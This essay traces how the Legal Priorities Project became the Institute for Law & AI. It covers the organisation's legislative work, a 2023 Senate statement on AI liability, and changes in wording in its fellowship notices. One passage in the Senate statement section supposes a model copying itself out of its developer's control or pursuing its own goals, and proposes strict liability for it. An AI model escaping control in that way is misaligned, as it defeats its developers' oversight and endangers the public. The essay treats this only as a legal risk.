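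Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, sat in on 59 online LPP meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022, and interviewed 53 people at LPP and other organisations in the field. He later joined LPP's strategy discussions and spent a year there as a senior research fellow, so he is a sympathetic witness. He found that the advocates he studied were "code switching" when they spoke to policymakers. One told him that "you need to speak a different dialect with them".

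That remark concerned effective altruists' habit of stating how confident they are in each claim, which the interviewee thought officials would dislike. It does not show that LPP avoided talking about existential risk. In an internal document that Bliss read, LPP aimed for policymakers to know and value research on existential risk. In 2022 LPP also studied how ordinary people understand the term, partly to help lawmakers define it. However, one interviewee in policy work guessed that 99.5 percent of policymakers did not seriously believe humans could go extinct in the next hundred years.

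LawAI now sells the kind of direct help that LPP was wary of giving. It drafts model legislation, checks bills for loopholes and likely legal challenges, briefs legislative staff on narrow legal questions, and runs an emergency service. It has recently edited state and federal AI bills and written memos on how agencies could update AI rules quickly. Its clients are governments, nonprofits and companies, and it chooses projects partly by how well they fit its mission.

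On its website, LawAI describes itself as non-partisan and says it works with people "across political lines". It wants its recommendations to be actionable, and its staff talk to decision-makers to find out which questions are holding them up. LPP had similar ambitions in 2023, when it planned reports for particular decision-makers. The main difference is that LawAI will write the legal text itself.

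The organisation's work with policymakers had changed considerably by 2025. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, LawAI briefed congressional staff and published an analysis of the problems this raised under the Byrd Rule, which restricts what senators can put into such bills. LPP's 2023 policy would have allowed this work, since the proposal already existed. Later that year, LawAI questioned the legal basis of a planned executive order against state AI laws. One of its researchers, Charlie Bullock, also argued that Congress should override some narrow categories of state law in exchange for real federal rules.

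Christoph Winter went beyond the old policy in July 2025, when he urged the European Parliament to require AI agents to follow the law. Legislators had invited him to speak, but he was trying to persuade them to adopt an idea that LawAI's own staff had developed. He argued that laws express the collective will better than a company's chosen values do, that parliaments can change laws, and that agents that blindly follow orders are dangerous. A listener could accept all of these arguments about democracy without holding any view on human extinction.

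### The Senate statement of November 2023

On 8 November 2023, before LPP changed its name, its head of strategy, Mackenzie Arnold, addressed a bipartisan forum on AI, privacy and liability convened by the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023) has LPP's name in its heading but does not describe the organisation.

Arnold mainly argued that existing law would deal well with some harms from AI but leave other victims without compensation or penalise the wrong people. Arnold said Congress should act because courts can rule only on the cases in front of them and may be slow to adapt.

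Someone who uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon already knows that this is illegal and probably cannot pay the victims. The developer is better able to prevent the attack, but a court may decide that the developer is not liable because the attacker's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation. Arnold therefore wanted developers, and some companies that deploy AI, to face strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness.

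Arnold also asked Congress to consider either making developers liable for the misuse of stolen or openly published model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model, or requiring developers to keep them secure. Arnold pointed out that if a company is liable when thieves misuse its weights but not when it publishes them, it can escape liability by publishing. Congress could avoid this by covering both cases while limiting liability to the largest developers or offering protection to those that meet set conditions.

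Courts may treat harm from unexpected behaviour as unforeseeable and hold nobody liable. Arnold recommended duties to test models for new capabilities, monitor them after release, and repair or withdraw dangerous ones. If a model copied itself out of its developer's control or pursued goals of its own, strict liability would apply to any harm, and the developer should not be able to use the model's actions as a defence.

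Other recommendations would help victims recover money. A victim could collect the full amount from any responsible company, which would then settle with the others, and large developers would be less free to shift liability to smaller customers by contract. Arnold also wanted Congress to classify AI systems as products, preserve claims under state law, and make clear that Section 230 does not protect generative AI.

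Arnold did not mention existential risk, extinction, longtermism or future generations, but much of the founders' 2021 analysis is still recognisable. Arnold covered misuse and accidents at length but left out structural risks such as races between countries, probably because liability law can do little about them.

Arnold came closest to discussing catastrophe in recommending that Congress impose duties in advance for harms that nobody could easily contain or repair, including those from "uncontrolled model behavior". The prospect of paying compensation is a weak incentive to prevent a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Extinction is the extreme case, but Arnold's other example was a disruption of the financial system.

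The omission fits LPP's policy of avoiding a polarising tone. It also fits the occasion, because an expert writing a few pages on liability would naturally keep to that subject. Either way, LPP was already addressing Congress in terms much like those LawAI uses now before it changed its name.

LawAI's website carries Arnold's statement, *AI Insight Forum* (2023), with a summary that is milder in places. In the full text, Arnold called on Congress to limit the contracts that let developers shift liability. In the summary, Congress should "consider some limitations". Arnold also called for strict liability when models act on their own, but the summary asks only that the law hold some person or company responsible. The summary may be milder only because it is shorter.

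### Two fellowship notices

In June 2023, before the name change, the Legal Priorities Project advertised its *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* on the EA Forum as a chance to work on how law can "mitigate existential risks from artificial intelligence". Two of the four application questions were about existential risk, including one on how familiar applicants were with the debate. In February 2024, after the name change, LawAI advertised on the forum for people who wanted to address "risks from transformative artificial intelligence", and did not use the word "existential".

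The research topics changed much less. Seven of the nine that LPP suggested have a clear counterpart in LawAI's list: tort law, product liability, the major questions doctrine, the First Amendment, the powers of American agencies, the design of an international body, and the influence of different jurisdictions. LawAI dropped the role of litigation and writing a course syllabus. It added EU law, lessons from earlier attempts to regulate new technologies, and ways for agencies to adjust their rules as technology changes. It also suggested new questions about insurance and about powerful models that need little computing power.

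LPP had also used the phrase "transformative AI", in six of its nine topics. LawAI kept that term and removed the other. This widens the subject a little, because transformative AI could cause mass unemployment or concentrate power without threatening human survival.

LawAI had little need to avoid the words "existential risk" on the EA Forum, whose readers are among the people least likely to object to them. It may have wanted to use the same vocabulary for every audience, since officials and journalists can read the forum too. Its staff may also have come to think about the risks more broadly. The comparison is limited because the 2024 notice was shorter and referred applicants to a separate information pack for details.

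Applications fell after the wording changed. LPP received 864 in 2023, and LawAI later reported 638 for 2024. The 2024 deadline was only nine days after the forum post, which may explain the fall.

### A new purpose, or new words for the old one?

One reason to think the organisation's purpose really changed is that LPP wanted to protect future people from every serious threat, while LawAI deals only with AI. Some of its current work would also be a strange choice for people who cared only about extinction, such as its staff's advice in 2025 on how the proposed moratorium would affect federal broadband grants. Most of the staff have joined since LPP's time, and many may have come to work on AI law without sharing the founders' philosophy.

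The case for continuity rests partly on how LPP made decisions. According to Bliss, its staff chose an ultimate goal and worked backwards from it, revising the nearer goals whenever they learned something new. In the internal document he read, the ultimate goal was that "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded", which LPP called "far too vague to guide our decision-making". Early in the period Bliss studied, LPP concentrated on engineered pandemics because lawsuits over unsafe laboratories looked workable. It thought AI was important but harder to influence, and moved to it as legal and political opportunities appeared. On this account, LPP's ultimate goal stayed the same when it gave up pandemics for AI.

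Bliss watched LPP's staff debate whether to keep "rational" in the public description of their culture. Some feared the word implied that other people were irrational.

Traces of the older outlook remain. In the annual report for 2025, Winter wrote that legal decisions in the coming years "will plausibly shape humanity's trajectory for decades to come", though LPP would have looked much further ahead. LawAI also mentions in the report that a former fellow studies existential risk. LawAI's argument for "radical optionality", or leaving governments room to act, resembles an earlier one. Advocates told Bliss that people today should avoid irreversible steps so that future generations can choose for themselves. The resemblance may be accidental, since keeping options open is a common idea in economics and policy.

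The work on AI is better explained by continuity. The Senate statement came before the name change, and most of the fellowship topics remained after it. LawAI has not hidden its past, since its website names LPP and describes its earlier range of work. But continuity does not explain everything, because LPP's wider programme for future generations ended.

The two explanations are hard to separate because a law that stops terrorists from using AI protects both people alive now and future generations. They would predict different advice only where those interests conflict, such as over a rule that placed heavy burdens on living people but slightly reduced the chance of extinction. The bills and proposals LawAI reported working on in 2025 do not seem to have involved such a conflict.

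Outsiders were slower to adopt the new description. In 2024, after the name change, Bliss still wrote about LPP and called it the only legal organisation in the world focused on existential risk. That August, the EA Forum topic page had the new name but kept the old mission of mitigating existential risk. A later version of the page uses LawAI's own wording. Founders Pledge's donor profile, *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)*, falls between the old and new descriptions. It describes AI as potentially disruptive enough "to affect the trajectory of human civilization", but presents LawAI's aim as well-informed legislation.

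Critics say the wider existential risk movement draws attention away from present injustice. Bliss reports this criticism but thinks it rests on a shallow view of the people involved. Nobody seems to have made this criticism of LawAI by name or accused it of disguising its motives, and LawAI has not published a defence of its change of wording.
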